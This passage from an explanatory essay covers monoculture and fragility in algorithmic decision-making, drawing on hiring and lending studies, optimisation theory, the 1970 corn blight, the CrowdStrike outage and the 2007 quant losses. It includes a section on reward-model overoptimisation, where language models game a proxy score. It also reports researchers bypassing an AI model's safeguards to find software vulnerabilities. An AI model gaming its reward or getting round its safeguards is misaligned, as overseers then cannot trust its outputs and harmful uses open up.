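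In hiring, competition for the same people forces firms with a shared list to try lower-ranked candidates. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran another simulation, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, and repeated it 1,000 times. In each round, the firms took turns hiring the most promising candidate still available, and then every firm saw how all the hires had performed. Firms also saw five results for each candidate before the first round. These were the same five for every firm under monoculture, while each firm had its own five under polyculture.

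Under polyculture, the people hired still came closer to the best possible total performance, and the records led to fewer mistakes about which candidates were the best. This held for every number of firms tested and for both fixed and random hiring orders.

However, the ten firms in the polyculture start with 50 results per candidate between them, while the ten in the monoculture start with five. When Hedden and Raghavan gave a shared system all 50 results, it hired significantly better people than the polyculture did and was about as good at identifying the best candidates. Much of the monoculture's disadvantage in this simulation therefore came from starting with less information. The simulation is also a weak test of keeping separate records, because firms in every version saw everyone's results after each round. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that real firms rarely publish their employees'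 performance.

### Greedy and exploring algorithms on real applications

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) compared greedy and exploring algorithms using a large American company's records. The company received 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Its recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants on their résumés, and only a tenth of those they interviewed joined the company.

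Li and colleagues fitted both algorithms to applications from before 2018, then ran them on the 39,947 that came later, updating them after every 100 applicants. The greedy algorithm scored applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm, a form of upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, added a bonus to that score for applicants whose education, experience and other details were unusual in the data it had learned from. Each algorithm chose as many people to interview as the recruiters had.

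| | Recruiters | Greedy algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of those chosen whom the company would hire (estimated for the algorithms) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm produced about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the greedy algorithm, but it still did far better than the recruiters. The gap between the two algorithms seemed to close by the end of the sixteen months, although the estimates are too noisy to be sure. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 per cent, which was still above the recruiters' figure.

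The company never used either algorithm, so the study itself has a selective-labels problem. Nobody knows how an applicant would have done in an interview that never took place. Li and colleagues estimated this from the results of similar applicants who were interviewed, which works only if recruiters were not spotting qualities missing from the data. They had a good way to check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Applicants chosen for interview by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones.

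A more serious limitation is that "quality" here means being hired by this company. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had ratings of their work. Neither algorithm visibly learned anything during the sixteen months. The real applications therefore show that an exploring algorithm can choose very different people with a modest loss of quality by this measure, but the evidence that it learns faster comes from simulated changes in the applicants.

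Some common practices would strengthen the feedback loop beyond what this study found. Li and colleagues trained their models only on people who had been interviewed. They note that some developers instead count everyone who was not interviewed as unsuitable, so past rejections become evidence for rejecting later applicants.

### Platforms that already explore

Hedden and Raghavan raise and reply to the objection that large platforms do more than exploit what they already know. Google sometimes shows search results it expects to be worse to learn about them, and Netflix and LinkedIn also experiment.

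*Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) studied an app store that gives new advertisers a high initial quality estimate so that they win some auctions and the store can learn how good they are. Of the advertisers who first bid in the opening week of the data, 80 per cent had their ads shown at least 100 times within six months, and 20 per cent passed 1,000. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports a month-long test of a dedicated slot for new videos on a platform with billions of users. Viewing time fell slightly, but more new videos found an audience and creators uploaded more.

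A firm can easily underestimate these benefits. Su, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, found that ordinary A/B tests, which compare users who get a new feature with users who don't, often make exploration look neutral or harmful. One reason is that both groups watch videos from the same pool, so when one group discovers a good video, it soon reaches the other. A manager who relied on such tests would probably cut exploration.

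The reply works less well for employers and lenders. A platform learns within seconds whether someone likes a video, and a bad recommendation does little harm. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and can lose most of the loan if the borrower defaults. Li and colleagues found no reports of firms using bandit methods to screen job applicants, and believe that most commercial hiring algorithms are greedy.

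Hedden and Raghavan also reply that varied users explore on their own, so the system doesn't have to explore deliberately. If people have different tastes, or some ignore the recommendations, they will try options that the system ranks low. Even a small share of risk-seeking users can produce enough information for everybody, although cautious users add nothing. Variety among applicants helps a greedy lender in a similar way. A trader with large savings may pass the cutoff despite her occupation, and the lender then learns something about other traders from her repayments.

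This exploration is possible only where someone can overrule the system. Netflix viewers can search for a film that it did not recommend. A trader who is refused a loan cannot approve it herself, though a loan officer sometimes can. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in lending in which a structured way of handling disagreements between people and an algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. The gains came from correcting disputed cases without generally loosening standards.

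### What exploration costs the people involved

Exploration can reduce average performance only slightly. In a simulation of debt collection with a million borrowers per run, *JUBILEE* (2026) found that making 8 per cent of decisions at random for nine months lowered the system's performance score by about 0.5 per cent. The simulation did not measure the effect on the money eventually collected.

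Average results do not show who bears the harm of exploration. If only 60 per cent of a little-known group can repay, a hundred exploratory loans leave forty people with debts they cannot meet and damaged credit records. The lender learns something useful, and later applicants from the group may get fairer decisions, but the forty do not benefit. An exploratory job interview does less harm to the person invited, who loses a few hours and might get a job. The harm falls instead on applicants with better predictions, because each interview given to an unusual applicant leaves one fewer for them.

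The bonus in a UCB rule also directs these experiments towards the groups with the least data. These groups have the most to gain if the lender has underestimated them, but bear most of the harm if it has not. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that people would willingly use a system that sacrifices their interests to inform others.

### What the lender doesn't know when the mill closes

The lender loses a few percentage points of repayment by ignoring the traders while the town is stable. It loses far more after the mill closes, when the lender suddenly needs other borrowers.

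Suppose 900 of a lender's 1,000 past loans to mill workers were repaid, but only 3 of its 5 loans to traders. After the mill closes, only 30 per cent of mill workers repay. A greedy lender that gives all past loans equal weight would have to make another 1,000 loans to mill workers, and suffer 700 defaults, before their average repayment rate fell to the traders' 60 per cent. A sensible lender would give recent loans more weight and stop much sooner, but it would still have only five old loans from which to judge the traders.

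Li and colleagues simulated a similar change. They steadily raised one group's chance of being hired during 2018, until the company would have hired every member it interviewed, and left the other groups unchanged. The exploring algorithm quickly began to choose more people from the improving group. The greedy algorithm took much longer to do so, especially for groups it had rarely chosen before. When they lowered a group's chances instead, the exploring algorithm sharply reduced the number it chose from that group once it had detected the decline. These changes were extreme and gradual, so they show the mechanism more clearly than they show how either algorithm would respond to a sudden closure.

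After a shock, a planned experiment, with the number of cases and the end date fixed in advance, may work better than continuous exploration. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) compared the two in a single simulated system. Experiments were better when mistakes caused large losses and conditions might not have changed, because nothing limits the losses from open-ended exploration. Exploration could do as well when mistakes caused small losses or when the change was slow and broad. A lender that suspects trouble at the mill might therefore do best to make a fixed number of trial loans to traders.

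Separate lenders could help, since one of the ten may have lent to traders for years. But that lender's experience dates from when the mill was open. If the traders' main customers were mill workers, many traders who used to repay will now default, and even that lender will have to start learning about them again.

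## How tuning for expected conditions increases losses in rare ones

A greedy lender will know little about market traders when the mill closes. It may also have prepared badly for the closure itself, because protection against rare events uses money and staff time that could go towards common ones. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle studied what happens when a designer makes this trade-off as well as possible. They used the title as a name for systems that design or evolution has tuned for high output despite known hazards. Such systems cope well with those hazards, but small design flaws or unexpected events can badly damage them.

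### Dividing protection among three events

Suppose the lender faces one bad event each year. The chance is 90 per cent that the event is illness among borrowers, 9 per cent that it is a fall in house prices, and 1 per cent that it is the mill's closure. The lender has one unit of protection to divide among the three, and the loss from an event is one divided by the protection against it. If event i has probability pᵢ and protection rᵢ, the expected loss is

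p₁/r₁ + p₂/r₂ + p₃/r₃

A little more protection against event i reduces the expected loss at the rate pᵢ/rᵢ². If these rates differed, the lender could do better by moving protection to the event with the highest rate. At the best division they are all equal, so each event's share is proportional to the square root of its probability:

rᵢ = √pᵢ / (√p₁ + √p₂ + √p₃)

This is a special case of a formula in Manning, Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*. If loss were one divided by the square of the protection, the cube root would replace the square root.

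| Event | Probability | Share of protection | Loss if it happens | Loss with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 0.90 | 70% | 1.4 | 3 |
| Fall in house prices | 0.09 | 22% | 4.5 | 3 |
| Mill closure | 0.01 | 7% | 13.5 | 3 |

The optimised division has an expected loss of about 1.8, compared with 3 for equal shares. If the mill gets into trouble and the probabilities become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the optimised lender's expected loss rises to about 11.4, while equal shares still give 3. A lender that had known about the new conditions could have kept its expected loss to 2.3, so most of the increase comes from having prepared for different conditions rather than from the new ones being worse.

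The optimised lender has not necessarily made a mistake. With just two possible sets of probabilities, equal shares would do better on average only if the chance of the new set was above about 12 per cent.

### Firebreaks and very large fires

Carlson and Doyle's example is a forest on a 32 by 32 grid, where each square either holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands on one square. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. Empty squares act as firebreaks but grow no timber. The designer wants to maximise the average number of trees left after the fire.

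Sparks were most common in one corner and became rarer further away, following the tail of a bell curve. In one version, Carlson and Doyle started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always choosing the square that most increased the expected number of surviving trees. At its best, this method left trees on more than 90 per cent of the grid after an average fire. The resulting forest had many firebreaks and small patches of trees where sparks were common, and large unbroken patches where they were rare.

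Fire sizes in such a forest are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large fires are much more common than a bell curve would predict. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) calculated that the chance of a fire of at least size s is roughly proportional to 1/s^1.5 in a two-dimensional forest. Fires of at least size 10s are therefore only about 32 times rarer than fires of at least size s.

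This power law is weak evidence that real systems have been optimised. Newman and colleagues cite data on actual forest fires with an exponent of about 0.5. Manning and colleagues' model does give 0.5, but it is based on different assumptions about how protection works. *Re-inventing Willis* also criticises Carlson and Doyle for having to assume three other power laws to get theirs. Carlson and Doyle themselves call the power law the least important feature of these systems, and say their forest is not a realistic model of anything.

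The fragility does not depend on the exponent. If one tree grows in a firebreak, fire can spread to the next patch. If sparks land evenly across a forest designed for a bell-curve distribution of sparks, large fires become more common than small ones. A randomly planted forest does not have this problem, because the sizes of its fires do not depend on where sparks usually land. But in Carlson and Doyle's comparison, it had the fewest trees and the largest fires on average.

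### What a model does with rare cases

Fitting a model to average loss can have a similar effect. Suppose a simple model can give wages only one weight when it predicts repayment. In ordinary years the best weight is 1, because people with higher wages repay more. In years when the mill closes it is −1, because the best-paid mill workers have the largest debts. If closure years supply 0.5 per cent of the loans and wages vary equally in both kinds of year, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

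0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × (−1) = 0.99

The model is almost perfect in ordinary years and gets the relationship nearly backwards when the mill closes.

A more flexible model could avoid this if its data included the mill's order book, because it could use one weight when orders were healthy and another when they collapsed. A forester has to give up growing space for a firebreak, but a model can often improve on rare cases without getting worse on common ones. However, the lender has few closure-year loans, so the data may not determine what the flexible model does in those years.

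### Models that differ only under stress

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training method underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere.

In the mill town, people with high wages usually have large savings too. Suppose the two are so closely linked in the lender's records that a model based on wages, a model based on savings and any mixture of them predict repayment equally well. The lender then can't tell from held-out loans which model it has. Once the mill closes and the wages stop, only the savings model is still useful.

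D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where accuracy on the training data requires relying on a misleading cue. Doctors sometimes mark the skin around a suspicious mole with ink, and one image model came to rely on the ink. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, so any model that predicts as well as possible from those photographs will use it. With underspecification, a model that doesn't rely on a misleading cue may score just as well as one that does, and which one the developer gets depends partly on chance.

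To test for underspecification, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, then stress-tested them. Some stress tests compare results across groups of people, others use data from changed conditions, and others alter one detail of a case to see whether the prediction changes as it should. Models with similar ordinary test scores gave different results on the stress tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. This variation suggested underspecification, because a fault common to all the models would have lowered their results uniformly.

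*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, a later study by Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), suggests that such problems can be fixed without reducing a model's performance. They trained a neural network and a set of decision trees on the same data to predict ten-year survival for 85,432 American patients treated for prostate cancer. The two models differed greatly in how their predictions depended on the cancer's stage. Both conflicted with doctors' expectation that a more advanced stage never improves survival when everything else is equal. Vallon and colleagues surveyed clinicians about which factors should push the prediction in only one direction, and built the answers into the tree model. This did not reduce its performance, but the method can only correct behaviour that clinicians already know is wrong.

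Underspecification also makes it harder for a hospital to choose a supplier. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) extended a method for estimating how often medical-imaging papers wrongly claim that a new model is better. The original method had estimated that 86 per cent of classification papers had a more than 5 per cent chance of making a false claim. Allowing for differences between training runs raises the evidence needed to claim that a new model is better.

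A buyer with two models that agree on all past cases can look for new cases where they would disagree. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest stress test that can decide between them. For the lender, a few borrowers with high wages and no savings might be enough. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that developers must also study a model's internal structure, because good evaluation results do not establish how the model will behave in new settings.

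### Pushing a proxy too far

Optimisation can also produce unusual conditions without any outside shock. Institutions often cannot measure exactly what they want, so they use a proxy. A lender may want borrowers who repay over twenty years but fit its model to first-year repayment. The more strongly it selects for this proxy, the more it ends up with unusual borrowers who repay in the first year but not over the full twenty.

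The most careful measurements of this effect come from language models. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward model to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model to score highly on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model so they could calculate the "true" score of any answer. They fitted smaller reward models to its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised answers to score highly on the smaller models.

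The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the language model from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true score changes by

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The true score rises until d = α/2β and then falls, and at d = α/β the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model directly on the proxy's scores, gave a similar rise and fall with a different formula. Larger proxies and more data gave higher true scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons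 the proxies were barely better than chance.

For the true score to fall as the proxy score rises, very large errors must be more common than a bell curve allows, or the relationship between the two scores must change at high values. Suppose instead that the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and that the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 points above average on the true score. The proxy exaggerates the gain, but choosing answers with higher proxy scores still improves the true score.

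*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They assumed that the true scores of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and no method can use the data to do better than picking the best of them. If the divergence can be at most K, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given question, the average gain is at most

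σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Additional comparisons therefore have rapidly diminishing returns. Ten times as many justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. If every answer is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by about 38 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern using up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The pattern explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. They also cite earlier studies in which cautious scoring or ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation.

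Both experiments used a model in place of human judges, so neither measured how quickly a proxy diverges from real preferences. A lender is probably at less risk than a language model's developer, because a lender chooses among a limited number of applicants, while a language model can produce almost any text. The lender's risk grows if applicants learn what raises their score and change their behaviour accordingly.

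### Zillow's house purchases in 2021

The American property company Zillow ran a service that bought, renovated and resold homes, so its profits depended on forecasting house prices. In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had anticipated.

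According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold only 3,032. The write-down was about $31,000 for each home bought, or roughly 8 per cent of the average sale price implied by the company's revenue. Something must have pushed most of the prices Zillow paid in the same direction, because independent errors on individual homes would largely have cancelled out. If Zillow had been wrong by about 10 per cent on each home, independently and in either direction, the average error over 9,680 homes would usually have been only about 0.1 per cent. A forecast that missed a change in the market could have pushed prices in one direction, and so could sellers who accepted Zillow's offers mainly when they were too high.

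The size of the loss also depended on business decisions. If Zillow had bought only as many homes as it sold and overpaid by the same amount on each, the write-down would have been about $95 million. RISMedia (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, put its stock at around 9,800 homes, with 8,200 under contract. Zillow had paused its buying two weeks before the closure and blamed shortages of labour and supplies, according to Online Marketplaces' *A "Tough Day" at Zillow as Rich Barton Drops iBuying Bombshell*. In its results, Zillow also blamed that quarter's low revenue on limited capacity for renovation and resale. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* also cites the amount of capital the service required as a reason for the closure.

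The published figures do not show how much of the overpayment came from the forecasts and how much from managers' decisions about what to offer. They also provide no evidence that anyone had tuned the forecasts too closely to past data. But the case shows how a forecasting error that looks tolerable on one house can become very expensive when a company commits to thousands of purchases at once. Zillow survived partly because it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments and a profitable advertising business.

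### Putting rare losses into the objective

A designer who worries about rare disasters can include them in the objective. Newman and colleagues did this for the forest. If a fire burns a share s of the trees, they gave the outcome a value of

(1 − s)^α / α

and maximised the average. With α = 1, this is the same as maximising the average number of surviving trees. Lower values of α count large fires more heavily, and below zero the loss of the whole forest becomes infinitely bad.

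Very large fires became much rarer, and the average yield fell only slightly. On a 128 by 128 grid, it fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with α = −3, and to 0.888 with α = −5. Newman and colleagues warn that the loss of yield could be larger in other versions of the model.

Newman and colleagues' risk-averse forester still knows where sparks are likely to land. They expected the smaller patches to limit the damage if the pattern of sparks changed, but did not test this. In robust optimisation, the designer plans for such changes by specifying a range of possible conditions and choosing the design whose worst result within that range is best.

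In the lender's example, suppose the range contains only the original probabilities and the ones in which the mill will probably close. The table compares the robust design with three others, and adds a case outside the range, in which a fall in house prices becomes the most likely event:

| How the lender divides protection (illness, house prices, mill) | Expected loss, original probabilities | Expected loss, mill closure likely | Expected loss, house-price fall likely |
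|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the original probabilities (70%, 22%, 7%) | 1.8 | 11.4 | 5.1 |
| Allows a 10% chance that closure becomes likely (60%, 20%, 20%) | 2.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Best worst case for the first two columns (40%, 19%, 41%) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Equal shares | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Allowing for a 10 per cent chance of trouble at the mill adds only about 0.2 to the expected loss in ordinary conditions, and cuts the expected loss in the bad case by more than half. So a lender can optimise without becoming fragile if it optimises for a wide enough set of conditions.

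The robust design does well in both cases it was built for, but it is hardly better than the original if house prices become the main danger. The best protection against every possible set of probabilities would be equal shares, which cost the lender about 65 per cent more than the optimised design in ordinary conditions. Somebody has to decide which changes are worth preparing for, because the optimisation does not determine this.

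A lender can apply the same idea to a learned model by giving more weight to loans from bad years. But if only 50 of 10,000 loans come from bad years, each must count 199 times as much as a loan from other years for the two groups to have equal influence. The model may then fit the peculiarities of those 50 borrowers, and the next bad year may affect different people.

Weighting also does not protect against a danger that is missing from the records and that nobody has thought of. In the three-event example, an event that the lender left off its list gets no protection, so the loss is one divided by zero, which has no upper limit. If the lender kept a fifth of its protection as cash usable for any event, the loss from the unlisted event would be 5. Cash may protect less well against a particular event than a measure designed for that event, but the lender does not have to predict the event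 to benefit from holding cash.

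## Failures of shared systems in farming, computing and finance

An institution can fail to prepare for a danger even after someone has reported it. In 1961, plant scientists in the Philippines reported that a type of corn common in American seed breeding was unusually prone to a leaf disease. American breeders mostly attributed this to local conditions. Nine years later, the disease destroyed about 15 per cent of the US corn crop.

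### A shared trait in American corn

Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two parent lines. The seed grower plants them side by side and has to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Growers used to pay workers to pull off the tassels, the male flowers, by hand. In the 1950s, seed companies began to use a trait called Texas cytoplasm, which leaves the mother plants unable to produce pollen. The trait saved a great deal of labour, and by 1970 about 85 per cent of American hybrid corn carried it. Farmers could still choose among many varieties that differed in yield, height and ripening time, but most of those varieties shared this trait.

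The shock was a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The strain produces a toxin that acts on a protein in the plant's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy. Biologists later found that the same protein makes the plants sterile, so the labour-saving trait came with the weakness. Until the new strain became common, the weakness had caused American farmers almost no losses, and ordinary yield trials gave breeders no reason to avoid it.

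Wind carried the spores north from Florida and the Gulf coast during a warm, wet season, and the blight reached the northern Corn Belt within months. US Department of Agriculture figures show that the average yield fell from 85.9 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72.4 in 1970. The lost corn was worth about $1 billion at the time. Some southern farmers lost nearly everything, but if all the damage was to corn with the trait, that corn lost only about 18 per cent of its yield on average. Conditions in much of the country were not favourable enough for the fungus to cause the most damage it could.

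Farmers recovered because seed companies still had parent lines without Texas cytoplasm and still knew how to remove tassels by hand. The companies grew extra seed over the winter in warmer places, including Hawaii and South America. They did not have enough for every farm in 1971, but the weather was less favourable to the fungus and the average yield rose to 88.1 bushels. By 1972 they had enough normal seed for every farm. In *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*, the National Academy of Sciences (1972) warned that most other major American crops were also dangerously uniform.

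### One operating system and one faulty update

Computer security researchers borrowed the idea of a monoculture from farming. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Bace and colleagues (2003) applied it to Microsoft Windows, which ran on the great majority of personal computers. They feared that a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, could use a single flaw to reach nearly all of them. The Blaster worm had spread through Windows computers in this way a month earlier. They also argued that a dominant system attracts more attacks, because each flaw gives an attacker more victims. One of their proposals was that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

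The paper's argument does not depend on who paid for it, although its publisher was a trade association whose members included Microsoft's rivals. A better objection is that a second operating system brings its own flaws. If a thief needs to get into only one computer to steal a company's data, running two systems gives the thief more ways in. A second system does help, though, when the danger is that every computer stops at once.

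On 19 July 2024, millions of computers crashed at once, though no one had attacked them. The American security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches for intruders and runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files describing new kinds of attack. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one such file made Falcon check a twenty-first item when the program had supplied only twenty. Falcon tried to read the missing item from memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so the mismatch had gone unnoticed.

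CrowdStrike sent the file to all its Windows customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. Some customers had stayed one or two versions behind on Falcon as a precaution, but that setting did not cover these files. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres, because large organisations were CrowdStrike's main customers.

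The limit that Geer and colleagues proposed would not have prevented this, because Falcon ran on far fewer than half of all computers. A product with a tiny share of the market can still be a weakness shared by the organisations people most depend on.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for those that had. Many of them crashed again before they could download a correction, so staff had to restart them by hand and delete the file, often after finding an encryption key for each machine. CrowdStrike said about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than other airlines that used the same software. It told investors it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, at a cost of about $500 million. Delta blamed CrowdStrike, which blamed Delta's technology and response.

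### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A company that relies on an outside supplier's AI model can lose access to it without a technical failure. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

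The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers could not avoid the suspension by buying through a different cloud company, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered the same model and Anthropic had to restore it on each of their services.

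There is little evidence of how this affected dependent organisations. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* (2026) reports that Vercel, which gives developers access to many AI models through one service, lost Fable 5 for all its users and did not know when it would return. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports that Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), later described an abrupt cut-off for Europe. Neither account names a bank or hospital that had to stop making decisions. Few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days.

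Customers could use other models during the suspension. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its other models would stay available, and competitors' models were unaffected. Fortune (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as two weeks of work with the company. Fable 5 returned the next day, and Mythos 5 returned more slowly, starting with a set of American organisations.

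Fable 5 also returned slightly changed. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A company that had tested its tools on the original model would have had to retest them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that future export controls could affect any company whose internal tools or AI agents send data to a restricted model, even automatically.

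### Similar portfolios in August 2007

The earlier cases involved things that stopped working, but the shared element in August 2007 was a way of making decisions, so this case is the most similar to the ten lenders with one credit score.

Quantitative funds choose investments with statistical models of past prices and company accounts. Many bought shares their models rated as cheap and sold short those rated as expensive, meaning they borrowed shares and sold them in the hope of buying them back for less. A fund with equal amounts bought and sold short should gain or lose little when the whole market moves. In the second week of August 2007, several of these funds lost large sums, even though the American stock market rose on the first two days of the losses.

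Funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. If share i returned Rᵢ yesterday, the average share returned R, and there are N shares, the position in share i is

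wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − R) / N

The strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38 per cent in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007, probably in part because more investors were trading in similar ways. A fund could make up for this only through leverage, borrowing to take larger positions. Khandani and Lo assumed that for every dollar of its own capital, a fund held four dollars of shares and sold four dollars short.

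| Day in August 2007 | Simulated return | Return with leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund that held its positions through all four days would have lost about 7 per cent, while one that closed them on Thursday evening would have lost 25 per cent and missed the rebound.

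Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. A fund closing its positions sells the shares it owns and buys back those it has sold short. This lowers the price of the shares it sells and raises the price of those it buys, which hurts every other fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then have to close their positions too.

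A simplified example with no short selling shows how much the overlap matters. A fund has $100 million of capital and $400 million of shares, and its manager wants to keep that ratio of four to one. If share prices fall by 1 per cent, the fund has $96 million of capital and $396 million of shares. To restore the ratio, the manager must sell $12 million of shares, or 3 per cent of the original holdings, which leaves $384 million.

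Suppose ten such funds own the same shares, and selling 1 per cent of their combined holdings lowers the price by 0.2 per cent. The first round of sales then pushes the price down by another 0.6 per cent, which forces more sales and a further fall of 0.36 per cent, and so on. If L is the leverage, c is the fall in price from selling 1 per cent of the holdings, and x is the initial fall, the total fall is about

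x / (1 − c(L − 1))

Here the total fall is 2.5 per cent, and each fund loses about 10 per cent of its capital. If the ten funds owned different shares in equally active markets, each would be selling a tenth as much of any one share, so c would be 0.02. The total fall would then be about 1.06 per cent, and each fund would lose a little over 4 per cent of its capital. With shared holdings and leverage of six to one, the formula has no finite answer, and the selling continues until someone outside the group buys.

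The evidence for this account is indirect, because Khandani and Lo inferred the sales from simulated returns without seeing any fund's trades. In a later paper, they used transaction records to simulate a strategy that profits by standing ready to buy and sell. It normally made money but lost heavily that week. They concluded that similar funds had been reducing their positions since July and that, from 8 August, traders who normally took the other side temporarily withdrew. Prices recovered on the Friday because the companies were still worth about as much as before, and some investors still had the money to buy or keep their shares.

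### An orderly sale in 2026

Funds with similar positions can sell at the same time without causing a crash. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes hedge funds exiting government bond positions that many of them shared, around the start of a conflict in the Middle East. Their net borrowing against British government bonds was £100 billion in December and had fallen by about 40 per cent by mid-April. The sales amplified some price movements, but the market kept working.

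The Bank compares this with the autumn of 2022, when pension funds and insurers had to sell British government bonds after a sharp fall in prices. Their sales were about half as large as the hedge funds' in 2026 but took place over a week rather than a month, so the weekly pace was roughly twice as fast. The 2022 sales overwhelmed the market until the Bank stepped in.

Variety among investors also helped in 2026. Pension funds, insurers and asset managers were willing to buy, money market funds had plenty of cash to lend, and some hedge funds bought while others sold. The Bank credits part of this to larger cash reserves that regulators had pushed for since 2022. It does not attribute any of the sales to AI.

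### How widely financial firms use AI

Central banks now have figures on how many firms use AI and which suppliers they buy it from, but have published much less on how often the systems fail together.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 per cent use AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Four-fifths already deploy AI agents, but mostly to recommend actions for a person to decide on, and only 2 per cent have given agents broad autonomy. Even counting future plans, fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments.

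Figures for the rest of Europe are similar. The Brussels Times reports that nearly nine in ten of the largest euro area banks use generative AI. In a survey that Lagarde cited, however, only 5 per cent of asset managers gave AI even partial authority over investment recommendations or trades, so a repeat of August 2007 with AI agents making the trades is unlikely at present. But older statistical models already make many trading and lending decisions, and these surveys do not measure how similar those models are.

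### How concentrated the suppliers are

British regulators also asked firms to name their suppliers. The table sets the 2026 figures beside those from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024):

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
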